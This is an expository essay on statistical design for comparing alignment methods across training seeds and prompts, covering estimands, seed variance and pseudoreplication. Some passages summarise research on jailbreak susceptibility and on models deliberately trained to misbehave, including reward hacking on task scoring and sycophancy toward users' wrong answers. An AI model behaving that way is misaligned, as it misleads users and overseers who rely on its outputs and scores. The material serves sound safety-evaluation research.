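# Experimental design for comparing alignment methods across training seeds and evaluation items

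## What exactly is compared when two alignment methods are compared?

An alignment method is a training procedure that changes how a language model behaves, for instance so that it refuses harmful requests. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Two examples are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on sample answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of answers with the better one marked. To find out which of two methods works better, researchers usually train a few models with each, give all of them the same test prompts and compare the scores. Experimental design is the part of statistics that covers what to repeat, hold constant and randomise in such a comparison, and how much to conclude from the results.

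The scores depend on more than the methods. Two models trained with the same method, on the same data in a different order, will give different answers to some prompts. The scores would also change with a different set of prompts, or with a second run on the same set, since language models normally choose their words partly at random. Any of these differences could give one method a three-point lead.

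In an invented example, researchers compare two methods of safety fine-tuning, A and B. They carry out three runs of each method, where a *run* is one complete training of one model. All six runs start from the same *base checkpoint*, the pretrained model before alignment training, and each produces one *checkpoint*, the finished set of weights. Each finished model answers the same 400 harmful requests once, giving 2,400 answers. A language model acting as judge marks each answer as compliance or refusal. A model's score is its *harmful-compliance rate*, the share of requests it complied with.

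### Three claims and what each one estimates

Say the models from A comply less often. Someone could conclude any of the following:

1. This checkpoint from A is safer than that checkpoint from B on these 400 prompts (the *score claim*).
2. This checkpoint from A is safer than that checkpoint from B on prompts of this kind (the *checkpoint claim*).
3. Method A produces safer models than method B (the *method claim*).

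Each claim has its own *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. The term is common in clinical trials, where ICH's *E9(R1) Training Material* defines it as "what is to be estimated". *What Is Your Estimand?* advises stating it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model", which means deciding what to estimate before choosing a formula or a test.

Write $q_c(p)$ for the probability that checkpoint $c$ complies with prompt $p$, and let $a$ and $b$ be one checkpoint from each method. The score claim is about

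$$\theta_{\text{score}}=\frac{1}{400}\sum_{p=1}^{400}\left[q_a(p)-q_b(p)\right]$$

The researchers have both checkpoints and all 400 prompts. Apart from the judge's mistakes, they are uncertain only about each probability, because they saw just one answer per prompt. With a thousand answers per prompt, they would know this quantity almost exactly.

For the checkpoint claim, an average over a whole population of prompts replaces the average over 400:

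$$\theta_{\text{checkpoint}}=\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[q_a(p)-q_b(p)\right]$$

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in any evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, whose average is what we care about. Error then comes from which questions were drawn as well as from which answers were sampled. "Prompts of this kind" must also refer to a definite population, from which somebody could in principle draw 400 more.

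The method claim averages over runs as well:

$$\theta_{\text{method}}=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim A}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[q_r(p)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{r\sim B}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[q_r(p)\right]$$

where $r\sim A$ means a run drawn at random from all the runs that method A could produce. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, define the performance of a training pipeline in this way, as an expectation over the data it might receive and over every random choice in training and tuning. On this reading the three checkpoints from A are a sample of size three, and the luck of which three runs came up is a further error.

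One can also treat the runs as a sample and the prompts as fixed. This makes sense when the 400 prompts are themselves the standard, such as an official test that every model has to pass.

Whether to compare trained models or the methods that produce them depends on the decision being made. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells ships one trained classifier, so it needs to know which classifier is best. A company that sells a mail program that keeps learning to filter junk ships the learning algorithm, so it needs to know which algorithm is best. Similarly, a developer choosing between two finished checkpoints for release needs to compare the trained models, but one choosing a safety-training procedure for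 next year's models needs to compare the procedures. So, mostly, does anyone who publishes a paper about a method.

Researchers often treat a difference between two trained models as a difference between the approaches that produced them. *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) shows the problem by comparing a training approach with itself. The two sides used the same code and settings and differed only in their random numbers, yet a standard significance test on single pairs of models found a difference in 11 to 34 per cent of comparisons, depending on the task, where the accepted rate of false alarms is 5 per cent. The paper does not fault the test, which assesses whether one model would beat the other on the whole population of test items. Two models from the same approach often do differ in that way, and the mistake is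 to conclude from such a result that the approaches differ.

A more modest claim than any of the three is that some model did a particular thing on some occasion. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes a checklist for papers that exempts such existence proofs from its questions about generality. The exemption does not cover claims that a model has a capacity or trait, since these imply that the behaviour will recur. "Method A reduces harmful compliance" is a claim of this kind.

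### What can vary from run to run and from test to test

Two runs of one method can differ in any of the following.

- The base checkpoint. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave the same safety training to base models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Which jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) broke a model depended far more on its particular pretraining run than on the data behind that run.
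- Initialisation, the random starting values of the weights. Alignment training mostly begins from weights that pretraining has already set, so what is left to initialise is any new part, such as the small adapter matrices that some kinds of fine-tuning add.
- Data order. The review *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022) lists shuffling and the order of batches as sources separate from the initial weights.
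- The data subset, meaning which examples went into training out of all those that could have.
- Hyperparameter choice: the learning rate and the other settings that somebody has to pick because training does not learn them. Random search obviously involves luck. Bouthillier and colleagues count grid search too, since the grid itself is somebody's arbitrary choice.
- The stopping point. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports that accuracy on one benchmark, ARC Challenge, moved over a range of 1.7 per cent within the last 30 saved states of training for models with a billion parameters.
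- Hardware and software. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, the rounding differs, and the small differences grow.

That last item matters because a seed fixes only the randomness that the programmer controls. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order. After safety training, models from the reruns resembled those from the original run only slightly more than models from a different seed did.

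Two evaluations of the same checkpoint can also differ in their prompts, sampled answers and judge. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, separated the variation caused by answer sampling from the variation caused by training seeds. They ran a 440-prompt safety benchmark five times on a single fine-tuned model to measure the variation from sampling alone. Then they fine-tuned five models with different seeds and tested them at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most likely next word, so that they could attribute any spread in scores to the seed. At temperature 0.7, which is closer to ordinary use, every score reflects both sources of variation.

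The judge is a source of variation that is harder to handle. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of judged scores into parts for the scenario, the generated answer and the judge, and finds a substantial judge part for every model. A judge that is equally strict with all answers does little harm to a comparison, because its strictness lowers the scores of A and B alike and cancels out in the difference. But a judge that is especially strict with the style of answer A's models give biases the comparison against A. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, gives this effect its own term, which shrinks only when more judges score the answers, no matter how many prompts are used. Anand also found that the service relaying his requests to the judges had returned stored copies for 99.8 per cent of the repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent at first.

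A study's conclusions apply only to the conditions it holds fixed. The six runs in the example all start from one base checkpoint, so they show how A and B compare only on that checkpoint. If the researchers tuned each method once, the result applies to A and B at those settings, and any benefit from a lucky search for A's learning rate is attributed to A. Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) argue in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* that fixing every source of noise to make a result exactly reproducible limits the conclusion to a single training configuration on a single test set. I don't think a study must therefore vary everything. A developer with one base model may care only about that model, in which case the claim should name it.

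### Units, factors and designs

The rest of the vocabulary is standard statistics.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One complete training of one model with one method | Method A, trained once from start to finish |
| Experimental unit | The smallest thing that receives a method independently | The run: nobody can train one model with A for prompt 17 and with B for prompt 18 |
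| Training seed | The number that fixes the controlled randomness of a run | Seed 7 puts the training data in one particular order |
| Sampling seed | The number that fixes the randomness with which a finished model writes an answer | The same checkpoint refuses a request under seed 1 and complies under seed 2 |
| Variance | The average squared distance of values from their mean; its square root is the standard deviation | Run effects with a standard deviation of 0.03 have a variance of 0.0009 |
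| Standard error | The standard deviation an estimate would show if researchers repeated the study many times | 400 answers, each with a standard deviation of 0.40, have a mean with a standard error of 0.40/√400 = 0.02 |
| Fixed factor | A factor whose levels are the very ones of interest | Method, with the levels A and B |
| Random factor | A factor whose levels are a sample from a larger population | Run: a repeat of the study would train different ones |
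| Crossed design | Every level of one factor meets every level of the other | All six runs answer all 400 prompts |
| Nested design | Each level of one factor occurs inside only one level of the other | Run 1 of A belongs to A and has no counterpart in B |

Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on what the researchers want to conclude. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats raters and writing tasks as random because the results should carry over to other raters and tasks. It treats the two types of task as fixed because every form of the test contains both. Prompts are likewise fixed when the claim is about the score and random when it is about the checkpoint.

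Studies often combine nesting and crossing. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, safety-training runs are nested within pretraining runs, which are nested within datasets. Models are crossed with prompts, since every model answers every prompt.

Other sciences have most often gone wrong over the experimental unit. The primer *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* distinguishes it from the observational unit, which is the thing measured, and uses the term pseudo-replication for the error of analysing dependent observations as if they were independent units. *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed animal studies that treated the parents and measured the offspring. Only 22 per cent clearly replicated the correct unit, and 46 per cent had pseudo-replication. Training a model and counting each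 answer as a unit is like treating a mother and counting each pup as a unit. For a claim about the methods, the example has three units per method, however many prompts are used.

### A model of one score

An additive model writes each score as an average plus one departure for each source of variation:

$$Y_{mrpk}=\mu_m+b_p+c_m d_p+u_{mr}+g_{mrp}+e_{mrpk}$$

The subscripts identify the method ($m$, A or B), the run of that method ($r$, from 1 to 3), the prompt ($p$, from 1 to 400) and the answer ($k$, always 1 in the example). $Y$ is 1 if the judge marks the answer as compliance and 0 if not. $\mu_m$ is the harmful-compliance rate of method $m$ over all the runs it could produce and all prompts of the same kind. The difference $\Delta=\mu_A-\mu_B$ is the estimand of the method claim, and a negative $\Delta$ means A is safer.

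| Symbol | What it stands for | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| $b_p$ | How much prompt $p$ raises or lowers compliance under both methods | Not needed: it cancels when both methods get the same prompts |
| $d_p$ | How far the true A-minus-B difference on prompt $p$ lies from $\Delta$ | 0.20 |
| $u_{mr}$ | How far one run lies from its method's average, over all prompts | 0.03 |
| $g_{mrp}$ | Run-by-prompt interaction: how far one run departs on one prompt from what the terms above predict | 0.15 |
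| $e_{mrpk}$ | The luck of a single answer | 0.40 |

The constant $c_m$ is +½ for A and −½ for B, so the true difference on prompt $p$ is $\Delta+d_p$. All the departures have mean zero and are independent of one another.

The model is an approximation because each score is either 0 or 1. It can predict probabilities below zero, and the random variation in an answer's score actually depends on the prompt. With a compliance probability of $q$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.40 at $q=0.2$ and 0.50 at $q=0.5$. The 0.40 is a typical value across prompts. The approximation is good enough for averages over hundreds of prompts.

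The three estimands now fit into one notation. For the first run of each method,

$$\theta_{\text{method}}=\Delta$$

$$\theta_{\text{checkpoint}}=\Delta+u_{A1}-u_{B1}$$

$$\theta_{\text{score}}=\Delta+u_{A1}-u_{B1}+\frac{1}{400}\sum_{p=1}^{400}\left(d_p+g_{A1p}-g_{B1p}\right)$$

So the run effects $u$ are part of what we estimate when we compare two checkpoints, but they are a source of error when we compare the methods. If methods A and B were equally safe on average, the difference between the true rates of one checkpoint from each would still have a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042.

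Anand points out, for his own version of the model, that a design without repeats cannot separate the highest-order interaction from the residual noise. The example has only one answer per prompt from each checkpoint, so $g$ and $e$ merge into a single term with a standard deviation of √(0.15² + 0.40²), about 0.43. Separating them would require more answers from the same checkpoint to the same prompt. The model also has no term for the base checkpoint, the hyperparameters, the temperature or the judge, because the example holds each of them fixed. $\Delta$ is therefore the difference between A and B for that base checkpoint, those settings and that judge.

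## How much do results change when only the seed changes?

In the example, one run of a method typically differs from the method's average by three percentage points, but that figure is invented. Researchers have measured real figures by training the same model several times with the same method and data, changing only the seed.

Fraser and colleagues measured the effect of the seed in ordinary fine-tuning, which often weakens a model's earlier safety training even when the new data is harmless. They trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They repeated every combination with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They tested every checkpoint on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and scored its harmfulness as the share of requests it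 fulfilled. The largest difference between seeds came from Llama trained on Dolly for four passes, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Some of those nine points probably come from answer sampling, since the widest spreads appeared at temperature 0.7. A rough calculation separates this from the effect of the training seed. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of 0.09 suggests a standard deviation near 0.039. Answer sampling alone, with one answer to each of 440 prompts, would give at most 0.020. Subtracting the variances leaves about √(0.039² − 0.020²), or 0.033, for the training seed. This is close to the example's 0.03 but probably higher than is typical, because Fraser and colleagues singled out this case for having the widest spread. Five runs also give only a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

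A spread of this size can change a conclusion. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have found the opposite.

### Which jailbreaks work, and how often

Chang and colleagues separated the effect of the post-training seed from the effect of everything that came before it. They took 75 base models, each with one billion parameters, from the public collection DataDecide. The models came from 25 *data recipes*, each a pretraining corpus together with its filtering and mixing choices, with three pretraining runs per recipe. They put each base model through the same safety training twice, with a different post-training seed each time, which produced 150 models. The safety training consisted of supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference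 optimisation, and the seed changed only the order of the training examples.

Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. A model's *vulnerability* on a prompt is the share of its coherent answers that were not refusals, and its profile is the set of its vulnerabilities on all the prompts. To test whether two models break on the same prompts, the authors correlated their profiles. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' vulnerabilities, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line.

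With only 20 answers per prompt, even two identical models would correlate below 1, so the authors corrected for this noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the raw correlation and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two profiles. The authors estimated each reliability by comparing a model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones. For the recipe they studied most closely, reliabilities were about 0.945, and two models built on the same base checkpoint had a raw correlation of 0.930, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

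| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation | A prompt that breaks one model at least 9 times in 10 does the same to the other | A 10 to 20 point lead of one jailbreak template over another reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order of the three correlations was the same in all 25 recipes. Profiles were distinctive enough to match every model to the other model from its pretraining run, among all 75 runs. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, 98 per cent of the matches were still correct.

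But the correlation ignores the overall level. If one model complied ten points more often than another on every prompt, the two would still correlate at 1. The harmful-compliance rate in the example is an overall level, so the relevant result for that kind of score is how much the models differed in average vulnerability. The data mattered more here. The recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance between models (95 per cent interval 12 to 70), the base checkpoint within a recipe for 32 per cent (16 to 59), and the post-training seed for 19 per cent (11 to 37). The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the three sources is uncertain, though none looks negligible.

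One model's average vulnerability typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the error from measuring a recipe with one model was about as large as the differences between recipes. Comparing two recipes using one model from each reversed the order given by their six-model averages 23.4 per cent of the time.

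The example's six runs all start from one base checkpoint, so only the part of this spread that comes from the post-training seed applies to them. If the 32 to 19 ratio also holds for the rates as the judge marked them, the base checkpoint contributes about 2.7 points to the 3.44-point spread and the post-training seed about 2.1. (The squares of these two figures add up to roughly the square of 3.44.) Chang and colleagues also changed the seed for the preference-optimisation stage alone, starting three times from the same fine-tuned model. The three resulting models differed in refusal rate by up to 2.8 points on one source of prompts and up to 7.6 on another.

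These results come from small models in one family. All had at most one billion parameters and went through versions of the same post-training pipeline. When the authors replaced the safety data in one recipe with data from other public sources, they found nearly the same loss of correlation between pretraining runs. The judge is a greater weakness because it labelled many refusals as compliance, and an audit against human labels reduced the average vulnerability from 0.528 to 0.278. When two authors labelled 1,200 answers by hand, models from the same pretraining run still agreed more closely than models from different runs. The difference in uncorrected correlation was 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels.

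Results may also have agreed closely across post-training seeds partly because those seeds controlled so little. In many fine-tuning set-ups, the seed also affects random adapter weights or the answers sampled during training, so changing it could alter the results more. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, an older language model, in which a new fine-tuning seed changed task predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. Because every model received the same safety training, the experiment measures how much one method's results vary across seeds. The difference between two methods could vary more or less.

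### Why the same seed gave a different model

Chang repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which should have reproduced it. After safety training, though, models from any two of these three runs correlated at only 0.844 on average. For the same recipe, models from different pretraining seeds correlated at 0.814 and models from a single pretraining run at 0.985. Reusing the seed therefore recovered less than a fifth of the agreement lost by pretraining again with a new seed.

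Runs with the same seed differ because of rounding differences on graphics processors, which the seed does not control. The authors compared three short runs with one seed. After the first training step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed, by a few parts in a million overall. After 100 steps the difference was about 2 per cent. In the full-length rerun, the weights at step 2,500 were 86 per cent as far from the original as the weights of a run with a different seed, and at the last step, 69,369, they were 94 per cent as far. The authors suspect a routine in the attention calculation that adds up its results in no fixed order, but they did not isolate it.

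A change of hardware does not explain the result, because the two reruns used the same type of processor and software, and their models still correlated with each other at only 0.851. Other runs shared only the starting weights or only the data order with an earlier run, and neither produced a detectable increase in agreement.

So the seed of a long pretraining run is not enough to recreate a model, and anyone who wants to study that model needs its weights. Rerunning the same seed is very nearly as good as running a new one for measuring how much pretraining runs vary. However, the authors repeated only one base model, and their intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of base model.

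Post-training was more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated one preference-optimisation stage with the same seed, the two models correlated at 0.997, and their refusal rates agreed within 1.6 points on every source of prompts. They also repeated the whole post-training of twelve models with the same seeds, changing only how the processors divided the work. The mean correlation between each model and its repeat was 0.9999, although refusal rates on a single source moved by up to 2.23 points. The weights ended about a quarter as far apart as they do when the post-training seed changes. Post-training starts from trained weights and takes far less computation, which probably gives rounding differences less chance to grow, but Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

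### Some training methods vary more than others

The example gives methods A and B the same run-to-run standard deviation. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that this standard deviation can differ a good deal between real methods. They trained models on answers to opinion surveys, mixing the majority answers of Democrats and Republicans in eleven proportions, from only one party's answers to only the other's. Their agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match the Democratic majority, among questions where the model gives either group's majority answer.

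All the models began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then went through direct preference optimisation (DPO), and others through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that earned more reward. Everything was repeated with three seeds, which set the order of the data, the starting values of the adapters and the sampling during GRPO. The table gives the standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds, averaged over the eleven mixtures as a root mean square.

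| Model | Supervised fine-tuning only | Followed by DPO | Followed by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.064 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.064 |

DPO reduced the spread on all three models. GRPO roughly doubled it on Qwen and nearly tripled it on OLMo, but reduced it on Llama. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO varies more because models trained with different seeds write different answers during training and so receive different rewards. This is plausible but doesn't explain the Llama result. DPO also exaggerated the imbalance in the training data more than GRPO did, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1, where they have little room to vary. This may also explain DPO's low spread.

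The spread also varied with the order of the stages. With GRPO before DPO, it was 0.018 on Qwen, the lowest for that model, and 0.076 on OLMo, the highest in the study. Three seeds are too few to draw strong conclusions from these differences. The eleven mixtures add less evidence than they seem to, because for each seed the final DPO or GRPO runs all start from the same checkpoint, so any luck in that checkpoint affects all eleven.

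Suppose researchers compared DPO with GRPO on OLMo using one run of each. Seed variation alone would give the difference between the two scores a standard deviation of √(0.012² + 0.064²), or 0.065. Nearly all of that variation would come from GRPO, so adding GRPO runs would improve the comparison far more than adding DPO runs.

One way to handle variation between seeds is to average several runs. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), a study of fine-tuning that makes models misbehave, by default reports the mean of three seeds for each experiment. If runs have a standard deviation of 0.03, a mean of three has a standard error of 0.017. Readers also need the three separate results, or their standard deviation, to see whether the runs agreed.

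In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven consistency training methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave, and measured how much the rate of misbehaviour changed. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related inputs, or to keep to the answers it already prefers, usually without human labels. Across 602 runs, the standard deviation of the change was often larger than its mean, so they used the percentage of runs in which misbehaviour fell as their main measure, instead of the average change.

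By that count, misbehaviour fell in 72 per cent of runs on models with emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples. It fell in 63 per cent of runs on models that cheated on the scoring of their tasks, but in only 25 per cent of runs on sycophantic models, which agreed with users' wrong answers. It fell in 50 per cent of runs on models that had learned a misleading shortcut for rating restaurant reviews, the rate expected by chance.

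A few extreme runs cannot dominate a count of signs, but the count discards the size of each change. Africa and Mani used five seeds for each of their smaller models, and their figures pool the seeds with different models and methods, so the variation does not come from seeds alone. The choice of model clearly mattered, since consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points on the Llama base models and lowered it by 0.2 on the instruction-tuned versions. Each deliberately misaligned model also had several runs, so the runs are not all independent and the paper's very small p-values are probably too small.

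### Variation between answers from one finished model

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how much the sampling seed matters by giving 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model classified each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests received more than one verdict.

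Those percentages combine the effects of seed and temperature. At a fixed temperature of 1.0, 13 to 24 per cent of requests received more than one verdict across the five seeds. At temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference, 5 to 12 per cent still did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding on the processors and to the judge. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature zero came from the judge alone.

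These percentages are not comparable with the nine-point range in Fraser's study, so they don't show that sampling matters more than training. The share of requests with mixed verdicts depends heavily on the number of answers collected for each request. A model that refuses a request 95 per cent of the time and otherwise complies will give a mixed result in 23 per cent of sets of five answers and 64 per cent of sets of twenty. Over hundreds of requests, many of the changes also cancel out, because some requests move from refusal to compliance while others move the opposite way, and the overall rate barely shifts.

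Stability also depends heavily on the topic of the request. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89 per cent of the requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Much of a benchmark's sampling noise can therefore come from one category in which the right answer is unclear.

Removing sampling variation also takes much less compute. In Larsen's tests of Llama at temperature 1.0, a single answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 90.3 per cent of the time, and sampling more answers from the same checkpoint raised the agreement. Chang and colleagues collected 20 answers to each prompt and corrected for the remaining noise. The differences they found between pretraining runs therefore come from the models themselves, and more sampling would not remove them.

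### When the seed makes little difference

Some results hardly depend on the seed because the effect is so large. Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful in every combination of model and dataset they tried. Africa and Mani found that one method, which trains a model's internal activations to stay the same when a prompt contains misleading cues, reduced cheating in all 20 runs, by an average of 55 points. Chance is less likely to reverse a large difference than a small one. With one run of each method and a standard deviation of three points between runs, the less safe method would look safer 24 per cent of the time if the true difference were three points, but only about 1 per cent of the time if it were ten. Both figures ignore noise from prompts and answers.

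In other cases, runs seem to differ greatly until researchers test them on more prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules. They did not vary the seed itself, but their runs show the same problem. To find a run that behaved better in general than another and learned the financial data at least as well, they recorded the largest gap in alignment score between two runs in which the better-behaved one also had the lower training loss. On sets of 24 questions, the gap in harmlessness was 16 to 19 points out of 100. It was 4 points with 200 general questions and 2 points with 320 questions about harmful behaviour.

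The models had answered every question 50 or 100 times, so random variation between answers to the same question explains little of the larger gaps. More likely, the runs differed on particular questions (the run-by-prompt interaction $g$ in the model above), and 24 questions were too few for those differences to average out. A large gap between two runs on a short test may therefore be weak evidence of how they differ in general.

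Stability also depends on which result researchers take from the scores. In Chang's experiment, models that shared a pretraining run had profiles that correlated at 0.984, yet the same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most effective in only 67 per cent of pairs. With different pretraining runs, this fell to 27 per cent. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, and when several templates are almost equally effective, a small change is enough to put another one first. An average over thousands of prompts is much less sensitive to such changes than the top item in a ranking.

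It is less clear whether larger models vary less. In Chang's experiment, models that shared a pretraining run correlated at between 0.981 and 0.988 at all three sizes, from 150 million to one billion parameters, so size made no visible difference to the effect of the post-training seed. But these models are all far smaller than the ones people use every day. Africa and Mani included models with 70 billion parameters and found signs that consistency training affects them differently, for instance by making cheating worse. However, they trained each of those models with only one seed to save computation, so the differences could be due to chance rather than size.

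## Why can more prompts not replace more training runs?

A claim about two alignment methods covers all the training runs that could have been carried out, including those that were not. If a study trains three models per method, adding prompts makes the measurements of those six models more precise, but it can't show how models from other runs would have scored. Researchers may still be tempted to add prompts instead of runs, because training another model usually costs far more than testing a finished one on another thousand prompts.

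### The variance of the difference

Suppose researchers train $k$ models with each method, give all of them the same $n$ prompts and collect $r$ answers to each prompt from each model. They average A's scores, average B's scores and subtract. In the model of one score from the first section, the departures turn into averages, marked here with bars:

$$\hat\Delta=\Delta+\bar d+(\bar u_A-\bar u_B)+(\bar g_A-\bar g_B)+(\bar e_A-\bar e_B)$$

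The prompt's difficulty $b_p$ has dropped out because both methods face the same prompts. An average of $N$ independent values has a variance $N$ times smaller than one value has, and the variances of independent averages add up even when we subtract one average from the other. So all that remains is to count the independent values in each average. There are $n$ values of $d$, and for each method there are $k$ values of $u$, $kn$ of $g$ and $knr$ of $e$:

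$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta)=\frac{2\sigma_u^2}{k}+\frac{\sigma_d^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma_g^2}{kn}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{knr}$$

*Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) gives an equivalent formula for psychology experiments with one response per pairing of person and stimulus. The people correspond to training runs, and the stimuli, such as words or faces, correspond to prompts.

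The first term doesn't contain $n$ because each run has only one value of $u$, which enters all its scores. Averaging 400 or 4,000 copies of a number gives the same number. If a run's compliance rate happens to be two percentage points too high on all prompts, a longer test will only measure that excess more precisely.

The table applies the formula to the example, with one answer per prompt. The four middle columns are in squared percentage points, so they add up to the square of the standard error.

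| Runs per method | Prompts | Runs ($u$) | Prompts ($d$) | Run-by-prompt ($g$) | Answers ($e$) | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 400 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 400 | 18.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error from 3.2 points to 2.5, and adding more beyond that barely reduces it further. Ten runs evaluated on the original 400 prompts reduce it to 1.9 and require a third as many answers as three runs on 4,000 prompts. Collecting more answers per prompt helps even less than adding prompts, since unlimited answers from the original six models would only reduce the standard error to 2.7 points.

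The same limit applies to a study's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference. Judd and colleagues point out that when one of two samples stays fixed, enlarging the other raises power only up to a ceiling that can be well below 1. They found this surprised researchers, many of whom assume that enough participants will eventually make any study adequate. If A were really five points safer than B, three runs per method would detect it at the usual 5 per cent significance level 35 per cent of the time with 400 prompts, 51 per cent with 4,000 and 53 per cent with unlimited prompts. Ten runs and 400 prompts would detect it 74 per cent of the time. (These figures assume that the researchers know the variances. If they have to estimate them from three runs, power is lower.)

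### Pseudoreplication

With one run per method, researchers can still calculate a standard error. They take the difference between the two models on each of the 400 prompts and divide the standard deviation of those differences by √400. In the example this gives 3.2 points, but the correct figure for one run is 5.3. The correct figure for three runs is also 3.2, but this is a coincidence.

The calculation doesn't capture the run effects because they shift all 400 differences by the same amount, which leaves the scatter unchanged. If the model from A complies seven points less often, the 95 per cent interval from prompts alone runs from 0.8 to 13.2 points, so the result looks significant. The correct interval, which also accounts for run effects, runs from −3.4 to 17.4 points and includes zero.

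If A and B were equally safe, this procedure would still result in a false alarm 24 per cent of the time instead of 5. That is within the range Reimers and Gurevych found when they compared a training approach with itself. With 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate rises to 65 per cent, because more prompts narrow the interval around the difference between these two checkpoints, which is almost never exactly zero even if the methods are equally safe.

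This is the error that Lazic and colleagues counted in animal studies. Its name, pseudoreplication, comes from ecology. *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments* (Hurlbert, 1984) defines it as testing for treatment effects with an error term that does not fit the hypothesis. In one of Hurlbert's examples, an experimenter compares how fast maple leaves rot on a lake bottom at depths of 1 and 10 metres by placing eight net bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. A significance test on the sixteen bags is a legitimate comparison of the two spots, but it cannot show an effect of depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the experimental units. In a comparison of alignment methods, prompts correspond to the bags and training runs to the locations.

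Hurlbert reviewed 176 experimental studies and found pseudoreplication in 27 per cent of them, or 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests. He stresses that the error lies in the combination of design and analysis, so the same data can support a different claim. One run per method on 400 prompts is a good design for a claim about those particular checkpoints.

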